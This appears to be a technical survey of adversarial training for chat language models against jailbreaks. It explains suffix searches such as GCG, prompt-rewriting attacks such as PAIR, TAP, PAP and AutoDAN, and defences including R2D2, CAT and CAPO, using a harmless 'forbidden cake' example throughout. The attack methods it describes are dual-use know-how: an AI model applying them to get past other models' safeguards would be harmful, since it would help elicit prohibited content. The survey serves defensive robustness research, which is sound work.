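# Continuous and discrete adversarial training for language models: compute, robustness and side effects

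## Adversarial training and the two kinds of attack it can train on

Adversarial training makes a machine-learning model harder to fool. An attacking program alters the model's training inputs so that the model fails on them, and the model is then trained to respond correctly to the altered inputs. Researchers developed the method for image classifiers, where pixel changes too faint for a person to notice can turn a correct label into a wrong one. With chat models, the failure of interest is usually a harmful answer. The model would ordinarily refuse a request that its developer has prohibited, but it answers when the wording is changed.

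Developers can train a model against two kinds of attack. A discrete attack is text that a user could type. A continuous attack is a small change to the vectors that the model computes from text, and the altered vectors usually don't correspond to any text. Continuous attacks take much less computing to find than discrete ones. But people who use a chat model through its normal interface can only send text, so training on continuous attacks is useful only if it also protects against text attacks that were not used in training.

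### How a chat model reads a request, and why it refuses

The request "Tell me how to bake the forbidden cake" can serve as a harmless stand-in for a harmful one. We assume a developer has decided that its model must never give out this recipe.

A tokenizer first splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model then looks up each token's embedding, a vector (list of numbers), in a table called the embedding matrix, which has one for every token in the vocabulary. In many models of around 7 billion parameters, each embedding has 4,096 numbers, so the cake request enters the network as about eight vectors of 4,096 numbers each. Each layer of the network turns the vectors it receives into new ones, and these intermediate vectors are called hidden activations. The last layer produces a probability for each token in the vocabulary to come next.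 The model picks one of these tokens, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the process.

The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$p_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_i p_\theta(y_i\mid x, y_{<i})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $y_{<i}$ for the part of the answer already written. Attackers try to raise this number for a harmful answer, and adversarial training is meant to lower it again.

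A model that has only learned to continue text may well comply with a harmful request. Refusal training teaches it to decline by fine-tuning it further on example refusals or on human preferences between answers. In *HarmBench*, a benchmark of harmful requests, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) describe the result as a mechanism by which the model recognizes a harmful request and refuses it. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to comply despite this training.

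### The min-max objective

The standard formulation of adversarial training comes from work on images by Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. It nests one optimization inside another:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\;\max_{\delta\in T(x_j)} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_j+\delta),\,y_j\big)$$

- $f_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$.
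- $x_j$ is one of the $n$ training inputs, and $y_j$ is its correct output. Summing over all $n$ and dividing by $n$ gives an average over the training data.
- $\delta$ is the alteration, and $x_j+\delta$ the altered input.
- $T(x)$ is the perturbation set: all the alterations of an input $x$ that the attacker may choose from.
- $\ell$ is the loss, a number that grows as the output gets further from the correct one.

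The inner "max" is the attack, which searches $T(x)$ for the alteration that most increases the current model's loss. The outer "min" is ordinary training, which changes the weights to lower the loss on the alteration the search found. The search then repeats, because the old alteration may no longer be the worst one for the new weights.

The worst-case input changes when the weights do, so a weight update computed at one attacked input might not lower the worst-case loss. Madry and colleagues justify the update with Danskin's theorem. By this theorem, if the loss function is smooth, the gradient at the exact worst case gives a valid descent direction for the worst-case loss. Neural networks violate the smoothness assumption, and the search finds only an approximate worst case, but the worst-case loss still fell consistently in their experiments.

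Chat models require a change of goal. An image classifier should keep the same label when someone nudges the picture. For a chat model, as Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, put it, the requirement is output safety: no harmful content should come out, whatever prompt went in. The attacker therefore aims at a particular harmful answer $\hat{y}$, such as "Sure, here is how to bake the forbidden cake", and looks for

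$$\delta^{*}=\arg\max_{\delta\in T(x)}\; \log p_\theta(\hat{y}\mid x+\delta),$$

the alteration that makes that answer likeliest. Strictly speaking this is no longer a min-max over a single quantity, because the weight update will also reward the refusal, which the attacker ignores. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, mention a second attack that would make the refusal unlikely, and leave it for later work, noting that computing both would cost more.

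### Two perturbation sets

Discrete and continuous adversarial training have to differ only in $T(x)$, and can use the same requests, target answers, loss and update rule.

In a suffix attack, the most studied discrete kind, the attacker may append any string of $m$ tokens to the request. Written with $\mathcal{V}$ for the vocabulary and a semicolon for joining two strings, the allowed inputs are

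$$\{\,x;\delta \;:\; \delta\in\mathcal{V}^m\,\}.$$

The set is finite but enormous. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives about $10^{90}$ suffixes of length 20. Other discrete attacks rewrite the request itself, so their perturbation set is all the rewordings that still ask for the cake.

In a continuous attack the attacker adds a vector $\delta_i$ to the embedding $E(x_i)$ of each token, and may choose any vectors that are short enough:

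$$T_{\text{cont}}(x)=\{\,\delta \;:\; \|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon \ \text{for every } i\,\}.$$

The bars denote the vector's length, and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation radius. The attacker may move each of the eight embeddings in the cake request anywhere within a ball of radius $\epsilon$ around its original position. A variant called latent adversarial training applies the shifts to hidden activations instead.

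In *MixAT*, Dékány and colleagues (2025) treat rewordings, suffixes and balls as three choices of perturbation set within one framework, and note that a shifted embedding does not generally correspond to any token. The vocabulary is a set of isolated points in a space of thousands of dimensions, and nearly all of the ball lies between them. Moving embeddings also cannot reproduce a suffix attack, because a 20-token suffix adds 20 positions to the prompt and moving the eight existing embeddings adds none.

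An attacker can search the ball by gradient. The model's arithmetic is differentiable, so one computation gives the direction of shift that raises the probability of $\hat{y}$ fastest. The attacker moves the vector a small step in that direction, pulls it back to the edge of the ball if it has gone outside, and repeats. This procedure is called projected gradient descent (PGD). Searching over tokens is harder because a token such as "cake" can't be changed by a small amount, only swapped for another. A gradient can suggest promising swaps, but the attacker must run the model on the new text to learn a swap's effect.

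### Toward, away and utility

Having found $\delta^*$, the trainer needs a loss that says what the model should have done. Most of the methods use some version of the one that Mazeika and colleagues introduced with R2D2, their adversarial training on suffixes. In the form that Xhonneux and colleagues give it, the loss has three terms:

$$\underbrace{-\log p_\theta(y_{\text{safe}}\mid x+\delta^*)}_{\text{toward}}\;+\;\underbrace{\log p_\theta(\hat{y}\mid x+\delta^*)}_{\text{away}}\;\underbrace{-\,\log p_\theta(y_u\mid x_u)}_{\text{utility}}$$

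The toward term falls as a fixed refusal, such as "Sorry, I can't do that", becomes more probable under attack. The away term falls as the harmful answer becomes less probable. The utility term involves no attack and uses a separate set of ordinary requests $x_u$ with good answers $y_u$.

A toy example shows how the first two terms behave. If the model under attack gives the cake recipe probability 0.6 and the refusal 0.1, the toward term is 2.30 and the away term is −0.51. If an update lowers the recipe to 0.05 and raises the refusal to 0.9, the terms become 0.11 and −3.00. Lowering the recipe further to 0.0005 takes the away term to −7.6, and the term has no lower bound. The optimizer can therefore keep reducing the loss by making an already improbable answer even less probable, while degrading everything else the weights do.

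This seems to be a real hazard. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tried a training step of this type, which raises the loss on harmful answers while teaching refusals. They mixed the harmful prompts into mostly harmless instruction data. When harmful prompts made up 20% of the mix, the model answered most instructions by repeating "cannot" or "harm". At 10% and 5%, it still kept repeating a single token.

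Later methods handle the problem differently, and the evidence doesn't settle which is best. Mazeika and colleagues wrote the away term as $-\log(1-p_\theta(\hat{y}\mid x+\delta^*))$, which flattens out at zero once the harmful answer is improbable. Xhonneux and colleagues tried that form with continuous attacks but could not find a robust model that was at all useful. They kept the unbounded form and added cut-offs beyond which further progress barely lowers the loss. Hu and colleagues removed the cut-offs and reported better robustness.

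The utility term is meant to keep the model from learning to refuse everything. A model that answers every prompt with "Sorry, I can't do that" does perfectly on the toward term, and Jain and colleagues note that fine-tuning on harmful prompts alone quickly produces such a model. Some methods replace the utility term with a penalty for drifting from the original model. Hu and colleagues, for instance, use the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) between the original and trained models' predictions on ordinary prompts.

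### Why the inner search dominates the cost

A forward pass runs the model once on an input to get its output probabilities. A backward pass computes gradients, which the trainer uses to change the weights or the attacker uses to shift the embeddings. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass, so a total that counts the two equally is only an approximate measure of compute.

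Ordinary fine-tuning needs one forward and one backward pass per example. A $K$-step PGD attack adds about $K$ of each before each weight update, so with ten steps the attack already takes most of the compute. Text attacks need far more. Jain and colleagues observe that even strong adversarial training on continuous data uses fewer than 10 gradient steps per update, whereas the text attacks of the time needed thousands of model evaluations to work. The suffix search they tested against ran for 500 steps and used 513,000 evaluations across two models. Because the weights keep changing, a trainer who wants attacks on the current model has to keep rerunning the search.

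### The test attacks, and how to score them

The studies measure robustness by attacking the finished model with real text. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, divide such attacks into token-level ones, which insert or change individual tokens, and prompt-level ones, in which a person or another model reworks the prompt. Six names recur:

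- GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) leaves the request as it is and appends an optimized string of tokens, typically gibberish.
- PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) has a second language model reword the whole request, adapting to the target's replies.
- TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) also rewords the request with a second model, exploring several lines of rewording at once.
- PAP (Persuasive Adversarial Prompts) recasts the request using techniques of human persuasion.
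- AutoDAN takes jailbreak prompts that people wrote and evolves their wording with a genetic algorithm.
- Best-of-N makes many random changes to the surface of the request, such as its capitalization, and needs only one version to work.

The usual score is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that obtain the harmful answer. For a request $y$, an attack that produces test prompts $x_1,\dots,x_N$ and a model $f$, Mazeika and colleagues define it as

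$$\text{ASR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f(x_i),\,y\big),$$

where $c$ is a grader that returns 1 if the model's output carries out the request and 0 if not. For most requests their grader is itself a language model, which agreed with human labels about 93% of the time. It counts a clear attempt as a success even if the result is faulty, so a cake recipe with the wrong oven temperature still counts.

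Rates from different papers may not be comparable. Mazeika and colleagues found that, under older graders that looked for set phrases, changing how many tokens the model generates could shift the ASR by up to 30%, so they fixed the length at 512 tokens. Sample size also matters. Xhonneux and colleagues and Dékány and colleagues both test on 40 HarmBench requests, so each request accounts for 2.5 percentage points of the ASR.

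A model can also have a low ASR against each attack separately and still be vulnerable to several attacks used together. If GCG succeeds on 10 of 40 requests and PAP succeeds on a different 10, each has an ASR of 25%, but an attacker who tries both gets answers to half the requests. Dékány and colleagues therefore report the any-attack success rate, the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeds.

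### Before 2024

Continuous perturbations were used on language models well before chat models appeared, and for a different purpose, which was to improve accuracy on ordinary test data. Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, and Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, shifted the input embeddings of BERT and RoBERTa, models used mainly to classify text, and trained them to keep their predictions steady within a small ball around the original embeddings. Zhu and colleagues explicitly set security aside, and raised BERT's score on GLUE, a language-understanding benchmark, from 78.3 to 79.4. The extra passes slowed training even for these models, and training time is still a concern. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a competition entry that used FreeLB on a small model but dropped it for a larger one to save time. The first result for chat models was negative.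 Jain and colleagues judged it infeasible to run a suffix search during training, so they instead added harmful prompts written by people, paired with refusals, to the fine-tuning data of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. In the better of two runs, the success rate of plain harmful requests fell from 95% to 89%, and that of requests with an optimized suffix fell from 96% to 95%. This is weak evidence against adversarial training as such, because their procedure had no inner search. The prompts were fixed in advance, and none of them was a suffix optimized against the model in training.

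## Training on discrete attacks: optimized suffixes and R2D2

Jain and colleagues gave up searching for suffixes during training because the search took too long. R2D2 made this practical a few months later, and researchers have since found other ways to reduce the compute. All of these methods train the model on attacks that are less thoroughly optimized, shorter or different in kind, so the reduction is useful only if the trained model still resists full-strength attacks.

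### Why searching over tokens is slow

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, each additional token in a suffix multiplies the number of possible suffixes by 32,000. An attacker testing a million suffixes per second would need about a billion years to try every five-token suffix, and suffix attacks commonly use 20 tokens.

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) introduced GCG, which changes one token at a time. The attacker starts from a placeholder suffix, such as a row of exclamation marks, and tries to lower the loss $L=-\log p_\theta(\hat{y}\mid x;\delta)$. A 20-token suffix allows about 640,000 single swaps (20 positions times 32,000 tokens), too many to test them all at every step.

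The gradient gives a cheap estimate of each swap's effect. One backward pass yields $g_t$, the slope of the loss at the embedding in position $t$. If the attacker replaces the token $x_t$ with another token $i$, the predicted change in the loss is

$$\Delta L \approx g_t\cdot\big(E(i)-E(x_t)\big).$$

This estimate takes almost no compute for all 640,000 swaps. But it assumes that the loss changes linearly between the two embeddings, which are often too far apart for that to hold. *Faster-GCG* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared the predicted ranking of GCG's shortlisted swaps with their true ranking. The concordance correlation was 0.044, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

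The attacker therefore uses the gradient only to draw up a shortlist. With the standard settings, one step of GCG goes as follows:

1. Compute the gradient for the current suffix.
2. At each position, keep the 256 tokens with the best predicted effect. For a 20-token suffix this leaves 5,120 swaps.
3. Pick 512 of these at random and run the model on each resulting suffix.
4. Keep the suffix with the lowest loss.

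A 500-step attack needs 256,000 forward passes to optimize one suffix for one request. Mazeika and colleagues put the time at 20 minutes per test case for a 7-billion-parameter model on one A100 data-center GPU.

The search can also get slower as the defense improves. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) studies models trained never to write the word "purple". GCG needed longer suffixes and more steps against the fine-tuned and adversarially trained models, and the average search took 12 hours on one A100.

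### R2D2: keeping the suffixes between updates

Optimizing eight new suffixes before each of 500 weight updates would require 4,000 searches. At 20 minutes per search, this would take about 1,300 A100-hours. R2D2 avoids this by continuing from earlier suffixes instead of starting each search over. Mazeika and colleagues took the idea from work on faster adversarial training for image models. A small weight update changes the model only slightly, so an attack that worked before the update is a good starting point for the next search.

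R2D2 keeps a pool of 180 test cases, each consisting of an attack prompt and the harmful answer that it aims for. Training then repeats these steps:

1. Draw eight test cases from the pool at random.
2. Run five GCG steps on each against the current model, continuing from the stored prompt, and put the improved prompts back in the pool.
3. Compute the away and toward losses on the eight prompts, and an ordinary fine-tuning loss on UltraChat, a dataset of harmless conversations.
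4. Update the weights to lower the sum of the three losses.
5. After every 50 updates, reset a random 20% of the pool, so that the attacks stay diverse.

Mazeika and colleagues trained the base version of Mistral 7B, which had no chat or refusal training, for 500 updates. Each update ran five GCG steps on each of eight cases, for a total of 20,000 steps. Running a full 500-step search on each case at every update would have taken two million. The run took 16 hours on eight A100s.

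Because of the pool, R2D2 trains against weaker suffixes than the ones used to test it. The trainer draws a given test case only about once every 22 updates, so its suffix may be out of date by the time it is drawn again. Even a case that is never reset gets only about 110 GCG steps over the whole run, less than a quarter of the number in a standard attack.

The finished model still held up well against full-length searches. In the original tests, from February 2024, GCG succeeded on 5.9% of attempts against it, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat and 30.2% for Llama 2 13B Chat, the next most robust models. Mazeika and colleagues also tracked the loss during the attacks and found that GCG could not lower it much on the R2D2 model.

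Llama 2 Chat is a different model with different training, so these figures don't isolate the effect of R2D2. Zephyr 7B is a better control, because it starts from the same base model and uses much the same fine-tuning code. Every attack in the test succeeded less often against the R2D2 model than against Zephyr. The gains were smaller for attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR, TAP and stochastic few-shot. In stochastic few-shot, a language model writes new attack prompts after seeing examples of earlier ones. Averaged over all the attacks, both Llama 2 models were more robust than the R2D2 model. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that adversarial training may need to include several kinds of attack to give general protection.

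The R2D2 model scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, a test of knowledge and conversation, and Mistral 7B Instruct scored 6.5, but the test isn't designed to detect refusals of harmless requests.

### Training on short suffixes

Longer suffixes make stronger attacks but take more time and memory to optimize. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* that, to resist suffixes of length $M$, it should be enough to train on suffixes whose length grows only as $\sqrt{M}$.

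They prove a version of this for a much simpler system. The model is a one-layer transformer with linear attention. Its prompt contains $N$ worked examples of a linear regression task, each an input vector of dimension $d$ with its label, and the model has to predict the label of a new input. The attacker appends $M$ more examples and may shift each of their input vectors by up to $\epsilon$. Training uses $M_{\text{train}}$ appended examples and the test uses $M_{\text{test}}$. The theorem bounds the expected squared error under attack, $\mathcal{R}$:

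$$\mathcal{R}\;\le\;2\,\mathrm{Tr}\Big[\Lambda^3\big(\Gamma_{\text{test}}\Lambda+\epsilon^2\psi_{\text{test}}I\big)\big(\Gamma_{\text{train}}\Lambda+\epsilon^2\psi_{\text{train}}I\big)^{-2}+\Lambda\Big],\qquad \psi(M)=\frac{M^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(\Lambda)}{(N+M)^2}$$

Here $\Lambda$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\Gamma$ is a matrix that hardly depends on $M$ when the prompt is long. The length of the attack matters mainly through $\psi$, which grows roughly as $M^2$ while the suffix is short compared with the prompt. The test value of $\psi$ appears once in the numerator, and the training value appears squared in the denominator. If suffix lengths grow no faster than $N$, $\epsilon$ grows as $\sqrt{d}$ and $\Lambda$ stays bounded, the bound simplifies to

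$$\mathcal{R}\;\le\;O(d)+O\!\left(\frac{d^2}{N}\right)+O\!\left(N^2\,\frac{M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4}\right).$$

The last term depends on the ratio $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$, raised to the fourth power. If an attacker makes the suffix four times as long, the trainer can keep the bound unchanged by doubling the training suffix length.

This doesn't guarantee that the error is small, because $N^2$ multiplies the last term. The proof also covers a model trained on an upper bound of the adversarial loss. Its attacker shifts vectors instead of choosing tokens, which may be why *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) discusses the result under continuous adversarial training, although its experiments trained language models on real GCG suffixes.

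For those experiments, Fu and colleagues trained five chat models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens and attacked them with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens. They used a toward loss and a utility loss, with no away term, and included eight attacked prompts in each of the 125 updates. They also reduced the training search to 150 steps with 64 candidates each, or 9,600 candidate evaluations per suffix, about a twenty-seventh of the standard budget. The test was strict, because GCG ran for 500 steps and one harmful answer out of ten counted as a successful attack.

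Training on 20-token suffixes lowered the success rate of suffix attacks by at least 30% in every setting, including attacks with 120 tokens. The effect of length shows most clearly in a further test on the larger Vicuna-13B, where GCG had these success rates:

| Suffix length in training | 5-token attack | 20-token attack | 40-token attack | 80-token attack | 120-token attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
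| No adversarial training | 92% | 99% | 96% | 96% | 98% |
| 5 tokens | 11% | 30% | 53% | 67% | 68% |
| 20 tokens | 12% | 11% | 6% | 6% | 7% |

Training on five-token suffixes protected the model well against attacks of the same length but much less against long ones. Training on twenty-token suffixes protected it about equally well at every length, even against attacks six times as long.

For each of the five smaller models, GCG's success rate rose with $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$, and the correlation was above 0.7. This supports the theorem only loosely and doesn't single out the square root, because any quantity that grows with the attack length and shrinks with the training length would probably correlate with the success rate. With BEAST and GCQ, two other suffix searches, the correlation was significant for only some of the models. When Fu and colleagues trained on BEAST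 suffixes instead, the correlation reappeared for both BEAST and GCG on the two models they tried.

Training on suffixes gave mixed protection against attacks that don't use them. On Vicuna-7B, training with 20-token suffixes cut the success rate of DeepInception, which wraps the request in a fixed role-play scenario, from 76% to 0%. The same training cut the success rate of PAIR, which rewords the request, from 84% to 42%, and longer suffixes didn't lower it further (it was 55% at 50 tokens). R2D2's training on suffixes had also given only limited protection against reworded requests.

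Shorter suffixes save a modest amount of training time. Training Vicuna-7B took 10.2 hours with 5-token suffixes, 13.8 hours with 20 and 20.4 hours with 50. Across all five models, the range was 8.9 to 20.4 hours. A tenfold increase in length only doubles the time because the search tests the same number of candidates at every step, regardless of suffix length. Using 20 tokens instead of 50 saves about a third of the training time, but most of the search time remains.

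### Faster suffix search

A trainer could also keep the suffix long and find it with fewer evaluations. Li and colleagues made three changes to GCG. They penalize candidate tokens whose embeddings are far from the current token's, because the gradient's prediction is least reliable there. This raises the concordance between predicted and true rankings from 0.044 to 0.285. They favor the best-ranked swaps instead of sampling the shortlist evenly. They also record the suffixes already tested, because standard GCG uses about 6% of its budget on repeats.

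Together, the changes let the attacker test 64 candidates per step instead of 512 with about the same result. This cuts the number of evaluations from 256,000 to 32,000 and the time to find one suffix on Llama 2 7B from 49 minutes to 7. Probe sampling, an earlier method that uses a small draft model to screen candidates, took 12 minutes in the same comparison and found weaker suffixes.

*Mask-GCG* (2025) prunes suffix tokens that contribute little to the attack. In *Breadth Beats Depth* (2026), Xiao, Wei and colleagues run several short searches and continue only the promising ones, which reduces optimization time for several GCG variants.

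These speed-ups come from attacks on finished models, and they may not carry over in full to a training loop. R2D2 takes only five steps at a time, so there are fewer repeats to avoid, and the search gets harder as the model becomes more robust. Even with a sevenfold speed-up, each suffix would take minutes of computing if every search started from scratch. In 2026, Fu and Wang still described the search for discrete prompts as the obstacle to wider use of adversarial training.

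### Training against a learned prompt generator

A trainer can teach a second language model to write attacks, which avoids a separate search for each one. Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2024) built such a generator in *AdvPrompter*. To produce its training examples, they construct a suffix one token at a time. At each step, the generator proposes 48 candidates for the next token, the target model scores them, and the best few are kept. The researchers then fine-tune the generator to write the resulting suffixes directly. The method needs the target's output probabilities but not its gradients.

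The trained generator writes a suffix in one or two seconds. Training it against a 7-billion-parameter target took about 16 hours on two A100s, as much GPU time as roughly 100 GCG searches at 20 minutes each. Beyond about 100 prompts, the generator therefore uses less GPU time in total than GCG, and the saving grows with each additional prompt.

Paulus and colleagues used the generator to write 2,000 attack prompts and fine-tuned the target models to refuse them. For Mistral 7B, the share of requests on which at least one of six generated attacks succeeded fell from 93.3% to 1.9%, while its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 59.4 to 59.1. But these attacks came from the old generator. When they trained the generator further against the hardened model, its attacks were still about a third as effective as they had been against the original model. A fixed set of generated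 prompts has the same weakness as a fixed set of human-written ones, because attackers can adapt to the model trained on it.

Since 2025, several groups have trained the attacker and the defender together. In *Adversarial Preference Learning for Robust LLM Alignment* (2025), the attacker writes several versions of each prompt, the defender trains on the most effective one, and the attacker learns to prefer it over the least effective. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses a single model for both roles. The model rewrites a request as an attack and then answers it, and a reward model scores the exchange. Some requests are harmless, so the defender can't win by refusing everything.

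Liu and colleagues prove that if this game reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy, the defender answers every possible prompt safely. The defender can always refuse, which earns a reward of zero. If some prompt drew an unsafe answer, which earns a negative reward, the attacker would use that prompt and the defender would do better by refusing, so the game would not be at equilibrium. In practice, training doesn't reach an exact equilibrium, and "safe" means only that the reward model judges the answer to be safe.

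In experiments on five Llama and Qwen models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, self-play reduced attack success rates by up to 95%. Self-play, in which the defender keeps changing, also produced more varied attacks. An attacker trained against a fixed defender settled into a few patterns, such as framing requests as part of a "disinformation campaign".

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, object to using one model as both attacker and defender, since a model that can write harmful attacks when prompted is already unsafe as a defender. Their method, AdvGame, trains two separate models at the same time. It also drops the rule that one side's gain is the other's loss, because under that rule the attacker could win by making the defender write gibberish, which is neither a good refusal nor a helpful answer. In AdvGame, the attacker wins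 if the defender complies with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. The resulting defender was more helpful and harder to attack than the original model.

Researchers haven't settled on a schedule for training the two models. AdvGame updates them together, while *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) freezes one and trains the other, switching at regular intervals. *CoER* (2026) trains each model against both past and current opponents. It applies this approach to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads.

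Learned generators avoid the suffix search by using a different perturbation set, readable text. AdvGame deliberately keeps its attacker close to ordinary language, which makes the training problem easier. Training of this kind may do little against gibberish suffixes, the attacks that R2D2 handles best. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues leave those to filters that block high-perplexity text, to which a language model assigns very low probability. The gap in perplexity is large enough for such a filter to work on standard GCG. In the AdvPrompter tests on Vicuna-7B, GCG's suffixes had an average perplexity of about 91,000, compared with 12 for the generator's.

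## Training on continuous attacks: perturbed embeddings and activations

Continuous adversarial training doesn't search for text, and each attack takes so few gradient steps that the trainer can compute a new one on every harmful prompt before each weight update. This makes R2D2's pool of half-finished attacks unnecessary.

CAT and CAPO, both introduced by Xhonneux and colleagues, shift the token embeddings. Latent adversarial training (LAT) shifts hidden activations deeper in the network.

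### One training step of CAT

CAT trains on toward, away and utility losses, as R2D2 does, and differs mainly in how the trainer finds the attack. A batch has 64 examples, with seven ordinary requests from UltraChat for every harmful request from HarmBench, so the attacker works on eight prompts at a time. A training step on a harmful request $x$ with target answer $\hat{y}$ goes as follows:

1. Look up the embeddings of the tokens in $x$.
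2. Take ten steps of projected gradient descent toward $\hat{y}$, keeping each token's shift within the radius $\epsilon$.
3. Keep the final shift fixed, compute the toward and away losses on the attacked prompt and the utility loss on the ordinary requests, and update the weights.

The weight update changes only LoRA adapters, which are small matrices added to the model's linear layers. The original weights stay frozen.

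Each of the ten attack steps follows the update rule

$$\delta^{t+1}=\Pi_\epsilon\Big(\delta^{t}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta \log p_\theta(\hat{y}\mid x+\delta^{t})\big)\Big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi_\epsilon$ is the projection that shortens shifts longer than $\epsilon$. Xhonneux and colleagues write the rule without the projection, but their definition of the perturbation set requires it. The sign function replaces each nonzero coordinate of the gradient with +1 or −1, so those coordinates all move by the same amount.

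Suppose embeddings have only two dimensions, the radius is 0.1 and the step size is 0.04. The shift on the token "cake" is currently (0.08, 0.02), and the gradient there is (0.3, 2.0). Both gradient coordinates are positive, so the attacker adds 0.04 to each coordinate of the shift and gets (0.12, 0.06). The new shift has length $\sqrt{0.12^2+0.06^2}\approx 0.134$, which exceeds the radius. Multiplying it by 0.1/0.134 brings it back to the edge of the ball, at about (0.089, 0.045). Based on the gradient, the whole step, including this rescaling, raises the log-probability of the harmful answer (the cake recipe) by about 0.05, which would increase a probability of 0.20 to about 0.21.

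The example also shows a weakness of the sign rule, which moves both coordinates equally even though the gradient is almost seven times steeper in the second. If the gradient stayed the same, further steps would settle at (0.071, 0.071), where the attacker would get about four-fifths of the gain available at the best point in the ball, (0.015, 0.099).

### Choosing the radius

Training can only teach the model to resist shifts up to some size, because an attack with no radius (no limit on the size of the shift) always succeeds. When Xhonneux and colleagues removed the limit in a test, the attack's loss fell to zero on every model, including the adversarially trained ones.

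They set $\epsilon$ relative to the average size of the model's token embeddings, so a radius of 0.05 lets the attacker move each token by 5% of a typical embedding's length. The values they give in the main text and in the appendix don't agree for the two smallest models:

| Model | Main text | Appendix, CAT | Appendix, CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.05 |
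| Zephyr 7B | 0.075 | 0.075 | not listed |
| Mistral 7B | 0.05 | 0.05 | not listed |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.05 | 0.05 | not listed |

Anyone reproducing CAT on Gemma or Phi-3 must therefore choose between radii that differ by a factor of three. The step size is 0.001 for the two small models and 0.0001 for the three larger ones.

Xhonneux and colleagues also trained seven Gemma models with CAPO, varying the radius and one other setting. In the main text they associate a larger radius with more robustness and less utility, as one would expect when the model has to resist stronger attacks. But in the appendix they describe the opposite trend for the same experiment, so the experiment gives little guidance on choosing $\epsilon$.

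### The loss cut-offs

In early experiments, the away loss tended to dominate training. Models that had pushed it very far generally stopped answering harmless requests, and the toward loss caused similar problems. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore gave each loss a cut-off $c$, below which further improvement counts for almost nothing. If $L'$ is the original loss, the new one is

$$L=\begin{cases}L' & \text{if } L'>c\\[2pt] 0.999\,c+0.001\,L' & \text{if } L'\le c.\end{cases}$$

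The paper's printed formula reverses the two cases, which would weaken the loss while it is still high. The version above matches the appendix's description and the purpose of the cut-offs.

The cut-off is −5 for the away loss (−7.5 for Llama 2) and 0.5 for the toward loss. If the losses are logarithms of whole-answer probabilities, the away loss flattens out once the harmful answer's probability drops below about 0.7%, and the toward loss flattens out once the refusal's probability rises above about 61%. In the earlier cake example, the away loss would stop at about −5.0 instead of falling to −7.6.

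The cut-offs are two more settings to tune, on top of the radius, the step size and the weights of the three losses. Xhonneux and colleagues list the number of settings as a limitation of the method. Fu and Wang have since proposed adding a regularization term based on singular values.

### CAPO: comparing with the original model

CAT needs a utility dataset to keep the model from refusing everything, and training on that dataset can change the model's behavior on unrelated tasks. CAPO (continuous adversarial preference optimization) doesn't need a utility dataset. It adapts preference optimization methods, which train on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and measure progress against a frozen copy of the original model. The best-known of these methods is direct preference optimization (DPO), but CAPO uses a variant, identity preference optimization (IPO), that is less prone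 to overfitting.

In CAPO the refusal is the preferred answer and the harmful answer is the rejected one. Writing $\theta_0$ for the original weights, the loss on one prompt is

$$\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2,\qquad h=\log\frac{p_\theta(y_{\text{safe}}\mid x+\delta^*)}{p_{\theta_0}(y_{\text{safe}}\mid x)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(\hat{y}\mid x+\delta^*)}{p_{\theta_0}(\hat{y}\mid x)}.$$

The quantity $h$ measures how much more strongly the trained model favors the refusal under attack than the original model did without one. The setting $\beta$ fixes the target for $h$, which is 2 at $\beta=0.25$, the value listed for both CAPO models.

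Suppose the original model, given the plain cake request, refuses with probability 0.8 and gives the recipe with probability 0.04, so the odds are 20 to 1 in favor of refusing. Under attack, the model being trained refuses with probability 0.1 and gives the recipe with probability 0.6, so the odds of refusing are 1 to 6. Then $h=\log\frac{1/6}{20}\approx-4.8$, and the loss is about 46. The loss would reach zero if the odds under attack were $20\times e^2$, or about 148 to 1 in favor of refusing.

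Past that point the loss rises again, so CAPO needs no cut-offs. Xhonneux and colleagues leave out the utility data for a related reason. They say IPO implicitly keeps the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model small, so the model can't drift into refusing every prompt.

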